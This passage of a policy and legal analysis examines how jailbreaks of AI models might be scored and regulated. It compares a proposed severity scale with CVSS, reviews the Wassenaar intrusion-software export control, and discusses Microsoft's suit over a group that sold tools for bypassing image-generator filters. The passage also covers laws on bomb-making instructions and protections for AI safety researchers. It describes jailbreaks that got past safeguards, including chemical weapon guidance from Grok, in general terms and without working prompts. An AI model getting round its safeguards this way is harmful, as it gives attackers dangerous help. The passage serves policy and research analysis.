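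If jailbroken rival models count as existing tools, one careless developer lowers the severity rating of everyone else's jailbreaks, and companies with strong safeguards have less reason to maintain them. If they don't count, a regulator could suspend a model for giving help that attackers can easily get from a competitor. It seems better to count whatever attackers can reach when deciding whether to shut down a model today. But the law would then need to impose a separate duty on the careless developer, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for making that help available.

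Comparing each jailbreak with the newest public model can also miss gradual progress. Suppose a new model comes out every month and each helps attackers 10% more than the one before. After 12 months, attackers would get about three times as much help (1.1¹² ≈ 3.1), but a scorer could rate every jailbreak along the way Low because each adds little to what the previous month's model offered. A fixed reference date would avoid this, but it would bring back the Log4Shell problem, because the law would keep treating old abilities as new.

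An independent scorer would need the technique, access to the competing models and people able to judge the results, so scoring would probably take days at best. In June the government reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes, and Anthropic published its detailed comparison 18 days later. A law could allow a short emergency restriction during scoring, provided that the restriction ended automatically if no score arrived. The law would also have to require new scores at intervals, because the baseline changes.

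The draft doesn't let anyone use discretion to lower a level, so a developer appealing a rating would have to show that one of the four scores was wrong. To do that, it would need to see the evidence, and customers who had lost access might want to see it too. But publishing the technique would raise its discoverability score, so a public hearing could make the jailbreak more severe. A closed hearing with independent experts would avoid that, but the public would have to trust a decision it couldn't check.

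Because of these weaknesses, a score is a better basis for mild consequences than for drastic ones. For example, a High rating could require the developer to notify the government and present a plan for a fix within a week, which would do little harm if the score were wrong.

### What CVSS got right and wrong

Anthropic explicitly modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), as Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, maintains CVSS, which scores software flaws from 0 to 10 and rates those scoring 9 or more as critical. The basic score depends on factors such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over the internet, whether they need a login, and how much damage they could do to the system and its data.

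Log4Shell was given a CVSS score of 10 in 2021 and still has it, because CVSS rates the flaw itself, which is as dangerous as ever on a server that nobody has updated. CJS rates how much difference a jailbreak makes to attackers. CVSS users can adjust the base score for current threats and their own systems, but many use the base score alone.

This habit led to the best-known criticism of CVSS, which is that companies treat the score as a measure of risk and fix flaws in order of severity, although attackers only ever exploit a small share of published vulnerabilities. FIRST therefore also offers the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days. Both jailbreak frameworks try to avoid confusing severity with risk by rating likelihood from the start. But EPSS is trained on records of real attacks,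 and no comparable public record seems to exist for jailbreaks, so the frameworks' likelihood ratings will mostly be expert guesses.

Critics have also found that trained people score the same flaw differently. A software maker and the US National Vulnerability Database sometimes publish different scores for the same vulnerability, even though most CVSS questions are fairly factual. It is much easier to establish whether an attacker needs a login than how much more a jailbreak lets an expert do than any other tool would. Raters will probably disagree more about jailbreaks, and with only five levels, a small difference can move a finding across a legal threshold.

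A third complaint is that the CVSS formula makes rankings look like precise measurements. Anthropic's simple addition is easier to follow but has the same weakness. An extra point for discoverability, which a jailbreak might gain from a newspaper article, counts as much as an extra point for capability gain.

Some security specialists no longer rate flaws with a single number. Users of Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), developed at Carnegie Mellon University, answer a series of questions to reach a decision, such as whether to fix a flaw immediately or with the next regular update. A regulator could similarly ask whether attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, whether anyone is using the jailbreak and how soon the developer can fix it. The answers would determine the response, and the developer could see which answer to contest.

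CVSS scores are normally published with the answers used to calculate them, so anyone can see why a flaw got a 7 and dispute a particular answer. This practice is worth copying for jailbreaks. A rating could be published with its four scores, its date and the list of tools in the comparison, without revealing the technique.

The history of CVSS also suggests that others may write a voluntary score into contracts and regulations, whatever its designers intended. Under the payment card industry's security rules, for example, a company generally fails its external scan if it has a flaw with a CVSS score of 4 or higher.

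### Jailbreaks outside cybersecurity

Both frameworks cover only cyber misuse, so neither would rate the chemical weapon guidance that Barton-Cooper obtained from Grok in 2025. They could also underrate techniques that work in several fields. The jailbreaks in FAR.AI's tests got past safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. A CJS score for one of these would count the help with hacking but not the help with nerve agents, so an extremely dangerous technique could be rated Low.

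Extending the scales to biology would be difficult. An examiner can test an exploit by running it on a spare computer, but should not test instructions for making a pathogen by following them. The examiner would have to rely on specialists' opinions of the text or on safer substitutes for the experiment. The baseline is also less clear, because much of what an attacker needs is practical laboratory skill, and it is hard to tell how much of that a written answer provides. Yet the help that Anthropic fears Fable 5 could give to someone developing a biological weapon should score high for capability gain.

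## The 2013 export control on intrusion software

The Fable 5 order followed an earlier attempt by the Commerce Department to control hacking capabilities through export licences. In 2013 the United States and 40 other countries agreed to require licences for products that work with "intrusion software". They mainly meant spyware, but their wording also covered a lot of defensive work. They added exemptions in 2017, and the US version took effect only in 2022.

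### Why spyware became an export matter

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that coordinate their export controls on conventional weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Hinck's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (2018) explains that the group cannot bind its members. They agree on lists of items, and each member then has to require export licences under its own law. Companies can still sell a listed item if their government approves. Some countries adopt new lists faster than others. According to New America's *A Guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement*, South Africa's law referred to the 2010 lists, while Israel's automatically adopts each new version.

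After the Arab uprisings of 2011, journalists and human rights groups reported that Western companies had sold surveillance systems to governments in the Middle East and North Africa. According to Bromley's *Human rights, the European Union and dual-use export controls*, security forces used some of these systems in connection with torture and arbitrary arrests. Export rules did not cover most of the systems. Britain and France, which faced particular criticism, each proposed a new control, as Maurer (2016) told the US Helsinki Commission. The members adopted both in December 2013, one for intrusion software and the other for equipment that monitors internet networks. The control on monitoring equipment later drew far fewer objections.

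Wassenaar's members justified the intrusion software control by saying that such tools could harm international security. Bromley points out that Wassenaar's guidelines for dual-use goods do not mention human rights. This omission may help explain the problems that followed, since the control's supporters were worried about who bought spyware and how they used it, but the text described only what the software did.

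### What the definition covered

Software counts as intrusion software if it meets two conditions. First, someone must have specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat protective countermeasures, such as a sandbox that isolates a program from the rest of the computer. Second, it must do at least one of the following:

- extract data from a computer or other networked device, or change data on it
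- change the normal path of a program so that it carries out instructions from outside

The definition excludes debuggers, reverse engineering tools and a few other products. It still covers many exploits, because an exploit often has to bypass a countermeasure before it can make a program run someone else's instructions. A researcher's proof of concept may do the same.

The members did not control intrusion software itself. They controlled products for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with it, and the technology for developing it. A dissident who crossed a border with an infected phone would not need a licence, but the company that sold the police the system for infecting it would. So, on a plain reading, would many people who were trying to protect computers:

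| Ordinary security work | Why the control seemed to cover it |
|---|---|
| Selling a penetration testing product abroad | The product generates or delivers intrusion software |
| Explaining an unpublished exploit to a foreign software maker | The explanation is technology for developing intrusion software |
| Sending foreign colleagues the control software of a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) so they can help shut it down | The software communicates with intrusion software |
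| Selling a security product that changes the code of running programs | The product may meet the definition of intrusion software |

The last example comes from Hinck's account of objections by security companies such as Symantec and FireEye. Just Security warned that governments would struggle to write rules that covered the well-known spyware FinFisher without also covering information about vulnerabilities or software that updates itself.

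The control did not apply to published information, so a researcher could post an exploit publicly without a licence but might need one to send it privately to the foreign company that could fix the flaw.

### The US proposal and the reaction to it

In May 2015 BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, proposed a rule to put the control into US law. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (Federal Register, 2015) shows that the bureau knew the rule would affect security work, because it lists penetration testing products and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers" among the items covered.

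Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, with almost no exceptions apart from work for the US government. BIS promised to look favourably on exports to US companies' subsidiaries in most countries, to certain business partners in allied countries, and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It would normally have refused a licence for anything that contained or supported a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. But researchers who report new flaws routinely deal with zero-days. BIS could also have asked applicants for the relevant source code.

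BIS asked whether the rule would harm legitimate research. The Federal Register page lists 264 comments submitted through the government's website, and BIS later put the total at almost 300. Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) summarises the main objections: the entries covered more than their authors intended, legitimate transactions would need too many licences, and the control on technology could cripple research.

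Microsoft said people responding to a new vulnerability would need a licence before exchanging the information needed to fix it. BIS tried to reassure critics with 32 answers to frequently asked questions, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Cyber surveillance export control reform in the United States*. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, replied in his comment that the answers did not narrow or clarify the rule's wording.

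Several human rights groups had urged the US government to adopt the 2013 controls, in joint recommendations published by New America. But Hinck writes that human rights and internet freedom groups joined the industry in opposing the 2015 proposal. They still wanted to restrict spyware.

BIS dropped the draft. In March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker said the United States would try to remove the intrusion software controls from the Wassenaar list. Every member must agree to changes, and at the December 2016 meeting the US delegation, which now included security experts, won only minor adjustments.

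### The 2017 exemptions and the later US rule

The members agreed on larger changes in December 2017. The entry had covered any software specially designed to operate or communicate with intrusion software, and they narrowed it to software for the "command and control" of intrusion software. They exempted technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to, or analysing it with, the people responsible for getting it fixed, and incident response means doing the same for an attack. They also exempted software updates that the owner or administrator of the receiving system has authorised, provided the updates do not install intrusion software (Dechert, *Export Controls*, 2017).

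The exemptions for disclosure and incident response apply to technology, which includes technical explanations, but not to finished products. A researcher could now send a foreign software maker an analysis of a flaw without a licence, but a company selling a penetration testing product still had to check whether it was controlled. Testers also use command-and-control software to run simulated attacks, so the narrower wording still covered some of their tools. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017) lists no amendment to the definition of intrusion software.

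BIS published a new US rule in October 2021. It postponed the effective date from January to March 2022, according to Mohawk Global's *Interim rule for new cybersecurity export controls delayed to March* (2022), and finalised the rule that May after another round of comments (KPMG's *U.S. final rule, information security controls of cybersecurity items* (2022) summarises the result). The rule adopted the 2017 exemptions and added a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), under which companies can export controlled tools without applying for a licence. Whether they can use it depends on:

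- The country. ACE covers most of the world but not the few countries under the strictest US restrictions.
- The recipient. ACE generally excludes government users in countries of concern such as China, and private users in a smaller group of countries. It makes exceptions for some recipients, including the national incident response teams of Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan.
- The use. Exporters lose the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the tool to interfere with a system without its owner's permission.

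ACE also allows exports to private recipients in the restricted countries for vulnerability disclosure and incident response. This exception does not cover governments, but the separate exemption for technology does. A researcher might therefore be free to send a Chinese agency an analysis of a flaw but need a licence to send a tool that tests for it. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) argues that ACE depends so heavily on the facts of each case that it would help only a narrow subset of exporters, whereas BIS expected the whole rule to have little impact.

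ACE's rules are looser for foreign staff in the United States. The restriction on private users does not apply to releasing controlled technology to them, known as a deemed export, so a US security firm can generally share controlled tools with a Chinese engineer in its California office, unless the engineer counts as a government user.

### Whether the control hindered research

The best-documented case involves Mobile Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers break into phones. Hewlett-Packard (HP) ran it through its Zero Day Initiative, which bought the exploits and immediately passed the details to the phones' makers. HP pulled out of the November 2015 event in Japan. Jewel Timpe, who managed threat research at HP, told Threatpost that the company had found no quick way to get licences for exploits that had to cross borders during the contest. HP had reportedly spent over $1 million on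 legal advice. Timpe would not confirm that figure, but the organiser, Dragos Ruiu, vouched for it.

HP may also have withdrawn because it wanted to sell TippingPoint, the business that included the Zero Day Initiative, but this was probably not the main reason. An Ars Technica report linked by MacSurfer mentions speculation about the sale, and SecurityWeek's *Hackers Invited to Target VMware at Pwn2Own 2016* (2016) reports that Trend Micro announced that October that it was buying TippingPoint. If HP had withdrawn mainly because of the sale, it would probably have dropped the next contest in Canada too. Instead, it supported that event, and Timpe and Ruiu both found Canada's export rules much clearer.

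The control kept the contest out of Japan only briefly. eWeek's *At Mobile Pwn2Own, $215K Awarded for Android, iPhone Hacks* (2016) reports that the Zero Day Initiative held it in Tokyo in October 2016, more than a year before the exemptions. Trend Micro, which is based in Tokyo, owned the initiative by then and may have found the Japanese rules easier to manage.

In a second, weaker case, Grant Wilcox, a student at Northumbria University in England, removed several exploits from his 2015 dissertation on getting round a Microsoft security tool. He partly blamed Wassenaar, because he needed a licence to share the exploits with experts abroad. He could have published them openly without one, but the university's ethics board forbade it, and he told Threatpost that the board might have done so even without Wassenaar.

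Other evidence suggests that the control caused confusion and added legal costs. The organisers of the March 2015 Pwn2Own told entrants to ask their lawyers whether they needed export authorisation, according to Help Net Security's *Pwn2Own 2015*. The British government issued guidance on the control but told exporters to get legal advice because the guidance was not binding (iTnews, *Infosec pros hit back over new UK software export controls*). A large company can pay for legal advice, but an independent researcher might give up on a report instead.

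Many of the gravest warnings were predictions. Moussouris wrote in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* that licensing could have delayed the response to WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world in May 2017, by days or weeks. She does not say that it did, although by her account every member of the Wassenaar Arrangement except the United States had already adopted the 2013 controls. If the controls had hindered security work as severely as their wording suggested, defenders in Europe should have had plenty of examples by then. National authorities may have ignored ordinary research, as some of the control's supporters expected.

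But researchers who are discouraged from a project rarely announce that they have dropped it. *Adding exploits to Wassenaar was a mistake if you care about security* (2015), an essay on a security researcher's blog, argues that such a power can discourage research even if governments never use it. HP's withdrawal fits this argument, since no authority had refused it a licence. The evidence indicates that the control caused expense and some lost opportunities, but not that it halted security research.

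### What happened to the spyware companies

The control at first loosened supervision of one of its main targets, the Italian company Hacking Team. Italy had already begun requiring the company to get approval for each export, on human rights grounds and under separate powers. After the European Union put intrusion software on its control list, Italy replaced this requirement with a global licence in April 2015, according to Privacy International's *Hacking Team's Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities*. Hacking Team could then sell to 46 countries without seeking approval for each export. Help Net Security's *Hacking Team's global export license revoked* lists Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Egypt and Ethiopia among them.

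Italy revoked Hacking Team's global export licence in 2016, after hackers had published the company's customer list and after Giulio Regeni, an Italian student, had been tortured and killed in Egypt. Nobody outside the government knew whether either event was the reason. Hacking Team could still apply for licences for individual countries, and its spokesman expected approvals.

Other sellers moved or changed their business. Gamma Group, the company behind FinFisher, reportedly moved its spyware work to countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. According to the Internet Governance Project, the French exploit seller VUPEN said it would sell only to approved agencies in approved countries. VUPEN later announced a move to Singapore, which is not a member. Its new sales policy is probably the clearest sign that the control worked as intended, though a company that moves outside the arrangement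 can drop such a policy.

Bromley found that most surveillance companies seemed to accept the new rules. Governments could therefore examine sales they previously had no power to stop. This did not necessarily protect dissidents, since a licensing authority can approve a sale to a repressive ally. The control's vague wording was a problem for researchers, but Italy licensed Hacking Team's exports with a clear understanding of what the company sold.

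### How well the correction worked

The best defence of the control is that governments fixed it after hearing from experts. BIS consulted on its 2015 proposal even though it was exempt from the usual legal duty to do so. It then abandoned the draft, so no US researcher ever needed a licence under it. Security specialists joined the negotiations, and one of them, Moussouris, called the outcome a victory "not of perfection, but of progress". In her Luta Security post, she later cited the episode as a warning against the Fable 5 order, which took effect without consultation.

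This defence is largely accurate for the United States but less so for the members that had adopted the original text, where researchers waited four years for the exemptions. The critics also had unusual influence because large software companies and members of both parties in Congress supported them. Independent researchers might not have got as far alone. A national law on jailbreaks would at least be easier to amend, because changes would not need the consent of 40 other governments.

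### Using the same exemptions for jailbreaks

The disclosure exemption would be the easiest to copy. A law that restricted the sharing of jailbreaks could exempt anyone who reports one to the developer, and to other developers whose models might have the same weakness. But this would protect only the report. That was enough under export law, which applies when something crosses a border or reaches a foreigner, so a researcher could write and test an exploit at home without a licence. A ban on bypassing safeguards would apply from the first successful prompt, before there was anything to report, so it would need a separate exemption for testing.

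An exemption for incident response would work in a law but not in an AI model's filter. Under the export rules, the exporter decides whether an exchange is exempt. Exporters usually know whether they are dealing with an attack and who is helping them, and authorities can still check afterwards under the 2017 text. An AI model has to classify a request within seconds, often based only on what the user says. Developers could make their rules more like the export system by letting verified users declare what they are working on and auditing a sample later.

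The narrowing of the export control to command and control suggests regulating tools built to run attacks rather than the underlying knowledge. A similar rule for jailbreaks might restrict services that sell automated bypasses and leave individual prompts alone. Red-teamers also use automated tools, so the law would still have to consider who the customers are.

ACE's test of use comes closest to the line that penetration testers already observe, which is whether the system's owner has agreed. But it would be hard to apply to an AI developer, which answers millions of people and can't question each one as a seller of testing software can question its buyers. If one suspicious prompt were enough to give the developer "reason to know" of an attack, the developer would refuse far more legitimate requests to protect itself.

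The test is fairer to users, who generally know whether they have permission. But breaking into a system without permission is already a crime in most countries, so a rule based on this test would add little against cyberattacks. It would not work for biological weapons, because no one's permission could make an attack legitimate.

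## Microsoft's lawsuit over tools for bypassing AI safeguards

Microsoft has used the US law against breaking into computers to pursue people who bypassed AI safeguards. In December 2024 it sued ten unidentified people over a service that sold access to its image generator and helped users get past the content filters. But the group got in with stolen customer credentials, and the theft may have mattered far more to the case than the bypass.

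### The group Microsoft calls Storm-2139

Businesses can use OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL-E, through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. A customer's software identifies itself with an API key, a long string of characters that works like a password. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company discovered in late July 2024 that someone was using stolen keys to make images that its rules prohibit. The keys belonged to several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, whose accounts were charged for the images.

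Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes three roles in the network. Creators wrote the tools, providers adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels, and users made harmful images with them. The tools required no programming skill, and providers gave customers detailed instructions. The network produced thousands of these images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. Microsoft left the images and prompts out of its filings so that they would not spread further.

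Microsoft filed the case under seal in a federal court in Virginia, and the court made it public in January 2025. By then a judge had authorised Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on (Law360, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network*, 2024). Members of the group began to speculate online about who the unnamed defendants were. Some suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame each other, and others posted the lawyers' personal details.

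In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It had also identified a person in Illinois, but dropped its claims against that person for now to avoid complicating a possible criminal case. Microsoft said it was preparing to refer the matter to law enforcement in the United States and abroad.

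The allegations remain largely untested. The court granted a preliminary injunction, which normally requires a judge to find that the plaintiff is likely to win, but the judge apparently heard only Microsoft's side. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, which covers cases up to June 2026, credits the suit with cutting off the group's revenue but mentions no judgment, damages or arrests. It does report arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt after two of the company's other cases.

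Defendants in Iran or Vietnam may never appear in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia. Microsoft could then ask for a default judgment, which the same court granted it in *Microsoft Corporation v. John Does 1-8* (2015). A court that rules by default generally accepts the plaintiff's factual claims as true, and nobody argues against the plaintiff's reading of the law. Even a complete victory for Microsoft might therefore do little to settle whether bypassing an AI safeguard is illegal.

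### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main US law against hacking. It is a criminal law, but victims can also sue, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. Microsoft relied on the part that covers anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer "without authorization" and causes damage and loss as a result. Almost any computer connected to the internet counts as protected.

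Microsoft argues that only customers who have identified themselves may use the Azure OpenAI Service, and that the defendants got in by using other people's keys. It says its staff and lawyers then spent months investigating, which cost well over $5,000. This claim does not depend on the content filters or on what the images showed.

The same claim would almost certainly fail against paying customers, because they are authorised to use the service. Microsoft would have to rely on another part of the Act, which covers people who have some access but exceed it. The Supreme Court read that part narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had searched a licence plate database in return for money. The Court held that he had not broken the Act, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was improper.

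The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down. A developer could argue that a content filter is also a gate because it closes off part of what the system can do, but this argument is probably too weak to base a policy on. The Act's test is whether users obtained information in the computer that they were not entitled to obtain, and a newly generated image was not in the computer before the user asked for it.

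In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that once Facebook had told a company in writing to stay away, the company no longer had authorisation to access its computers. A jailbreaker who returns under a new name after a ban is therefore easier to sue than one the developer has never confronted.

### Section 1201 of the copyright law

Congress added section 1201 to the copyright law in 1998, mainly to protect films, music and software from digital piracy. The section forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and supplying tools designed mainly for that purpose. Microsoft accused the defendants of doing both.

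The copyrighted work in this case is Microsoft's own software, not the images. In its complaint, Microsoft says this software includes the filters, which it calls creative works based on "nuanced artistic and safety considerations". Microsoft asks for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts of circumvention, or between $500,000 and $6.25 million, and the same amount again for supplying the tools.

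The first of Microsoft's two arguments about circumvention is that the defendants got past the system that checks customers' keys. This argument is uncertain because US courts disagree on whether using someone else's valid password counts as circumvention. In *I.M.S. Inquiry Management Systems v. Berkshire Information Systems* (2004), a New York court decided that it does not, since the intruder had used the password system in the normal way and lacked only permission. Microsoft can reply that, besides entering a key, these defendants disguised their requests as genuine ones.

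Microsoft's second argument, made in one sentence of the complaint, is that the defendants also circumvented its content filters and so reached parts of its software that would otherwise have been closed to them. If a court accepted this argument, jailbreaking could break federal law even for people with paid accounts, including safety researchers.

Earlier cases could support either side. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), an appeals court found that a chip in printer cartridges did not control access to the printer's software, because anyone who bought the printer could read that software anyway. Paying Azure customers likewise use Microsoft's software with every prompt. However, they cannot read the code, so they may be more like the players in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010). MDY sold a program that played the online game World of Warcraft automatically and avoided its detection system.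 Another appeals court held that MDY had broken section 1201, even though its customers were paying players.

The comparison with the game is limited because Blizzard had created the world that its detection system protected, whereas a user who gets past an image filter receives a new picture that Microsoft did not create. Neither decision binds the court in Virginia, so Microsoft's second argument remains unresolved.

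### What would be left without the stolen keys

The complaint contains seven claims. Suppose the defendants had used their own paid accounts and had only bypassed the filters and shared the tools for doing so.

| Claim | What Microsoft says the defendants did | With their own paid accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Entered its computers without authorisation | Almost certainly fails as written |
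| Section 1201, circumvention | Got past the key system and the filters | Only the argument about filters remains |
| Section 1201, supplying tools | Provided technology designed for circumvention | Only the argument about filters remains |
| Trademark law | Made images with hidden data naming Microsoft as the source | Unaffected, but weak |
| Organised crime law (RICO) | Ran a scheme based on wire fraud and stolen credentials | Fails |
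| Trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property) | Used its computers without permission | Probably fails |
| Interference with contracts | Drained the accounts of Microsoft's customers | Fails |

The trademark claim looks weak because the hidden data accurately recorded that Microsoft's service had made the images. Microsoft argues that people might think it had sponsored or approved of them.

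Microsoft would gain a claim for breach of contract, which it did not bring. Its customer agreement says that customers must not "work around any technical limitations" in a product. This covers a jailbreak quite well, but the claim would be of limited use because Microsoft would normally have to prove what the breach had cost it, and a few unwanted images cost it very little.

In practice, a paying customer would probably not end up in court. According to the complaint, when Microsoft confirms that a customer has abused the service, the customer usually gets an email and a chance to explain or fix the problem, and may lose access if the abuse is severe or continues. Microsoft also gives approved customers full control over the filters, so getting unfiltered answers is not always against its rules.

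Three defendants in the complaint, Does 8, 9 and 10, allegedly used the stolen access but did not seem to have made any prohibited images. They appear to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark. Microsoft still sued them for unauthorised access, circumvention, trespass and interference with contracts. It sued nobody who had bypassed the filters from their own account. Microsoft's claims therefore seem to depend on the stolen keys, and a court could rule in its favour on that basis alone.

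Some accounts are not stolen but are opened under false identities. internetcases' *Computer Crime* describes a May 2026 decision in another Microsoft suit, in which the defendants had used shell companies and forged government IDs to get past identity checks. Microsoft had already revoked more than 200 of their certificates without stopping them, and the court considered this a reason to step in. Someone who lied to get into a verified access programme might be in a similar position, and the developer would have a much stronger case over the lie than over the jailbreak.

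### A law against teaching bomb-making for a crime

Microsoft's main claims turn on how the defendants got in. The US criminal provision 18 U.S.C. 842(p) turns on purpose instead. It applies to anyone who teaches or demonstrates how to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, or who distributes information about this. To convict, prosecutors must also prove one of two states of mind:

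- the defendant intended the information to be used for a federal crime of violence
- the defendant gave the information to a particular person, knowing that this person intended to use it for such a crime

The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone built a bomb.

The law took this form because the US Constitution protects much dangerous speech. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish someone for advocating violence unless the speech is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban on spreading bomb-making instructions for criminal purposes, but Congress first asked the Justice Department to study the issue.

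The department reported in 1997 that such instructions were easy to find in books and on the internet. It thought Congress could punish people who passed them on to help with a crime, but warned against a law that covered ordinary publishers who merely knew that some unknown reader might misuse the material. It therefore recommended separate rules for people who intended to help with a crime and people who knew that a particular recipient intended to commit one. Congress adopted this approach in 1999.

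In the same period, *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) supported the idea that instructions can lose their protection as speech. The families of three murder victims sued the publisher of a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed, and an appeals court let the case go ahead. But the publisher had agreed, for the purposes of the legal argument, that it intended criminals to use the book, which few defendants will concede.

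Prosecutors seem to have used section 842(p) only occasionally. Sherman Austin, who ran an anarchist website in California with bomb-making instructions, pleaded guilty and received a one-year sentence in 2003. That same year, the environmental activist Rodney Coronado answered a question at a talk in San Diego about how he had made a firebomb. The jury at his 2007 trial could not agree on a verdict, and he later pleaded guilty and received a sentence of a year and a day. In 2020 a judge sentenced Jarrett Smith, a soldier in Kansas, to 30 months for sharing bomb-making instructions online, including with an undercover FBI agent.

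Coronado's trial shows why such cases are hard. Nobody disputed that he had explained the device to an audience. The jurors had to decide what he wanted his listeners to do with the explanation, and they had little evidence beyond his words and his past. An undercover agent makes intent easier to prove, because the agent can mention a criminal plan and record the speaker's answer. Prosecutors may also prefer other charges, such as supporting terrorism, when they have evidence of a plot.

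Section 842(p) would do little about jailbreaks as it stands. It punishes teaching, so it does not cover someone who gets bomb-making instructions from an AI model for their own use, though other laws may apply if they start to build the bomb. The model cannot be prosecuted, and its developer rarely knows what a particular user is planning. The law also does not cover instructions for computer crime unless they concern one of the listed weapons.

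### A jailbreak law based on conduct and purpose

Lawmakers could write a similar offence for jailbreaks, punishing anyone who supplies a working bypass intending it to help with a serious crime, or who gives it to someone they know is planning one. They would have to list the crimes. If they copied the words "crime of violence", the law would probably not cover Storm-2139, whose customers wanted sexual images.

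Such a law would spare most researchers. Barton-Cooper, for example, would have committed no offence by reporting his Grok jailbreak to xAI, because he wanted the company to fix the fault. A penetration tester who jailbreaks a model to test a client's network would also be safe, without needing a licence or exemption. Unlike a content filter, a court can look at contracts, messages, payments and what the person did next.

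AI companies may also have better evidence of purpose than the prosecutors in Coronado's case. Microsoft generally stores prompts and images for up to 30 days, and a prompt asking how to attack a named hospital would help prove the user's intent. But careful criminals will claim to be testers, and a prosecutor would need evidence from outside the conversation to prove otherwise. Conduct such as theft or reselling access makes this much easier, because people rarely use stolen keys by accident and resellers will struggle to present themselves as researchers.

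The main weakness of these rules is that they take effect late. Microsoft discovered the abuse in July 2024 and sued in December, after the group had made thousands of images. By its account, the company had already ended the use of those keys by cancelling them in September. The lawsuit took away the group's website and exposed some of its members, which may have deterred others. Microsoft nevertheless warned the court that the defendants would probably start again if they obtained more keys.

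Acting after the fact is more acceptable for some harms than for others. A court can close a website and award damages for abusive images, although this does not undo the harm to the people in them. It can do very little after someone has released a pathogen, and a person willing to do that may not fear prison. Conduct and purpose rules therefore cannot replace safeguards against the worst outcomes. They are more useful against commercial services, which risk losing the customers, payments and website they need.

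A purpose rule would also miss people who are careless. Someone might post a universal jailbreak to impress other users, without wanting anyone to commit a crime or knowing of anyone who plans to. Their post could help more criminals than a private sale to one customer. Lawmakers could cover this by punishing recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. But a researcher who publishes a jailbreak because the developer has ignored private reports also knowingly takes a risk, so a court would have to decide whether publication was justified.

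## Legal protection for good-faith AI researchers

A law that punished only people who mean to help with a crime would spare most safety researchers, but developers could still ban or sue them for breaking the terms of service. In 2024 the US Copyright Office rejected a request to remove one legal risk, partly because it thought the relevant law probably did not cover jailbreaking. Researchers have since had to rely mostly on promises from the companies whose models they test.

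### The 2024 request for a copyright exemption

Section 1201, the copyright ban on circumvention that Microsoft used against Storm-2139, allows for exemptions. The Librarian of Congress can grant them every three years, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Existing exemptions cover repairing tractors and finding security flaws, according to 404 Media's 2024 coverage of the exemption request.

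A petitioner named Weiss asked for a new exemption to study bias in generative AI models. Other supporters wanted it to cover all "trustworthiness" research, which includes testing for discrimination, copyright infringement and harmful answers. These supporters included HackerOne, a group of academics, and the Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for legal protection of security research. The existing exemption did not clearly cover such work, because a model that gives racist answers does not necessarily have a security flaw.

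The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) reports that the researchers wanted to test whether hosted models produced content that the platforms prohibited, design prompts that got past the safeguards, and publish the results with the harmful parts removed or shortened. One study they cited had tried jailbreaks on 13 kinds of forbidden request, from malware to financial advice.

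The Justice Department supported an exemption. The opponents included a coalition of copyright owners, the organisations behind the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and the App Association, which represents app developers and AI companies. They complained that the proposed wording could cover DVD players or "any computer under the sun". They also argued that it was too early for an exemption because lawmakers were still working out how to regulate AI, and that the researchers' real obstacle was the terms of service.

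The Register narrowed the request to generative AI that companies host online. She found the research valuable and probably lawful under copyright's fair use rules, but recommended against an exemption. In October 2024 the Librarian adopted her recommendations in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). An official at the Office said the research fell outside section 1201 and the refusal was not a judgement on the research itself (IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024)).

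### Whether a jailbreak circumvents a protection

A technical measure only counts under section 1201 if it "effectively controls access to a work". This means that users normally have to supply some information, or apply some process, to get in. The Register considered three obstacles that researchers had described:

| Obstacle | How researchers get past it | The Register's view |
|---|---|---|
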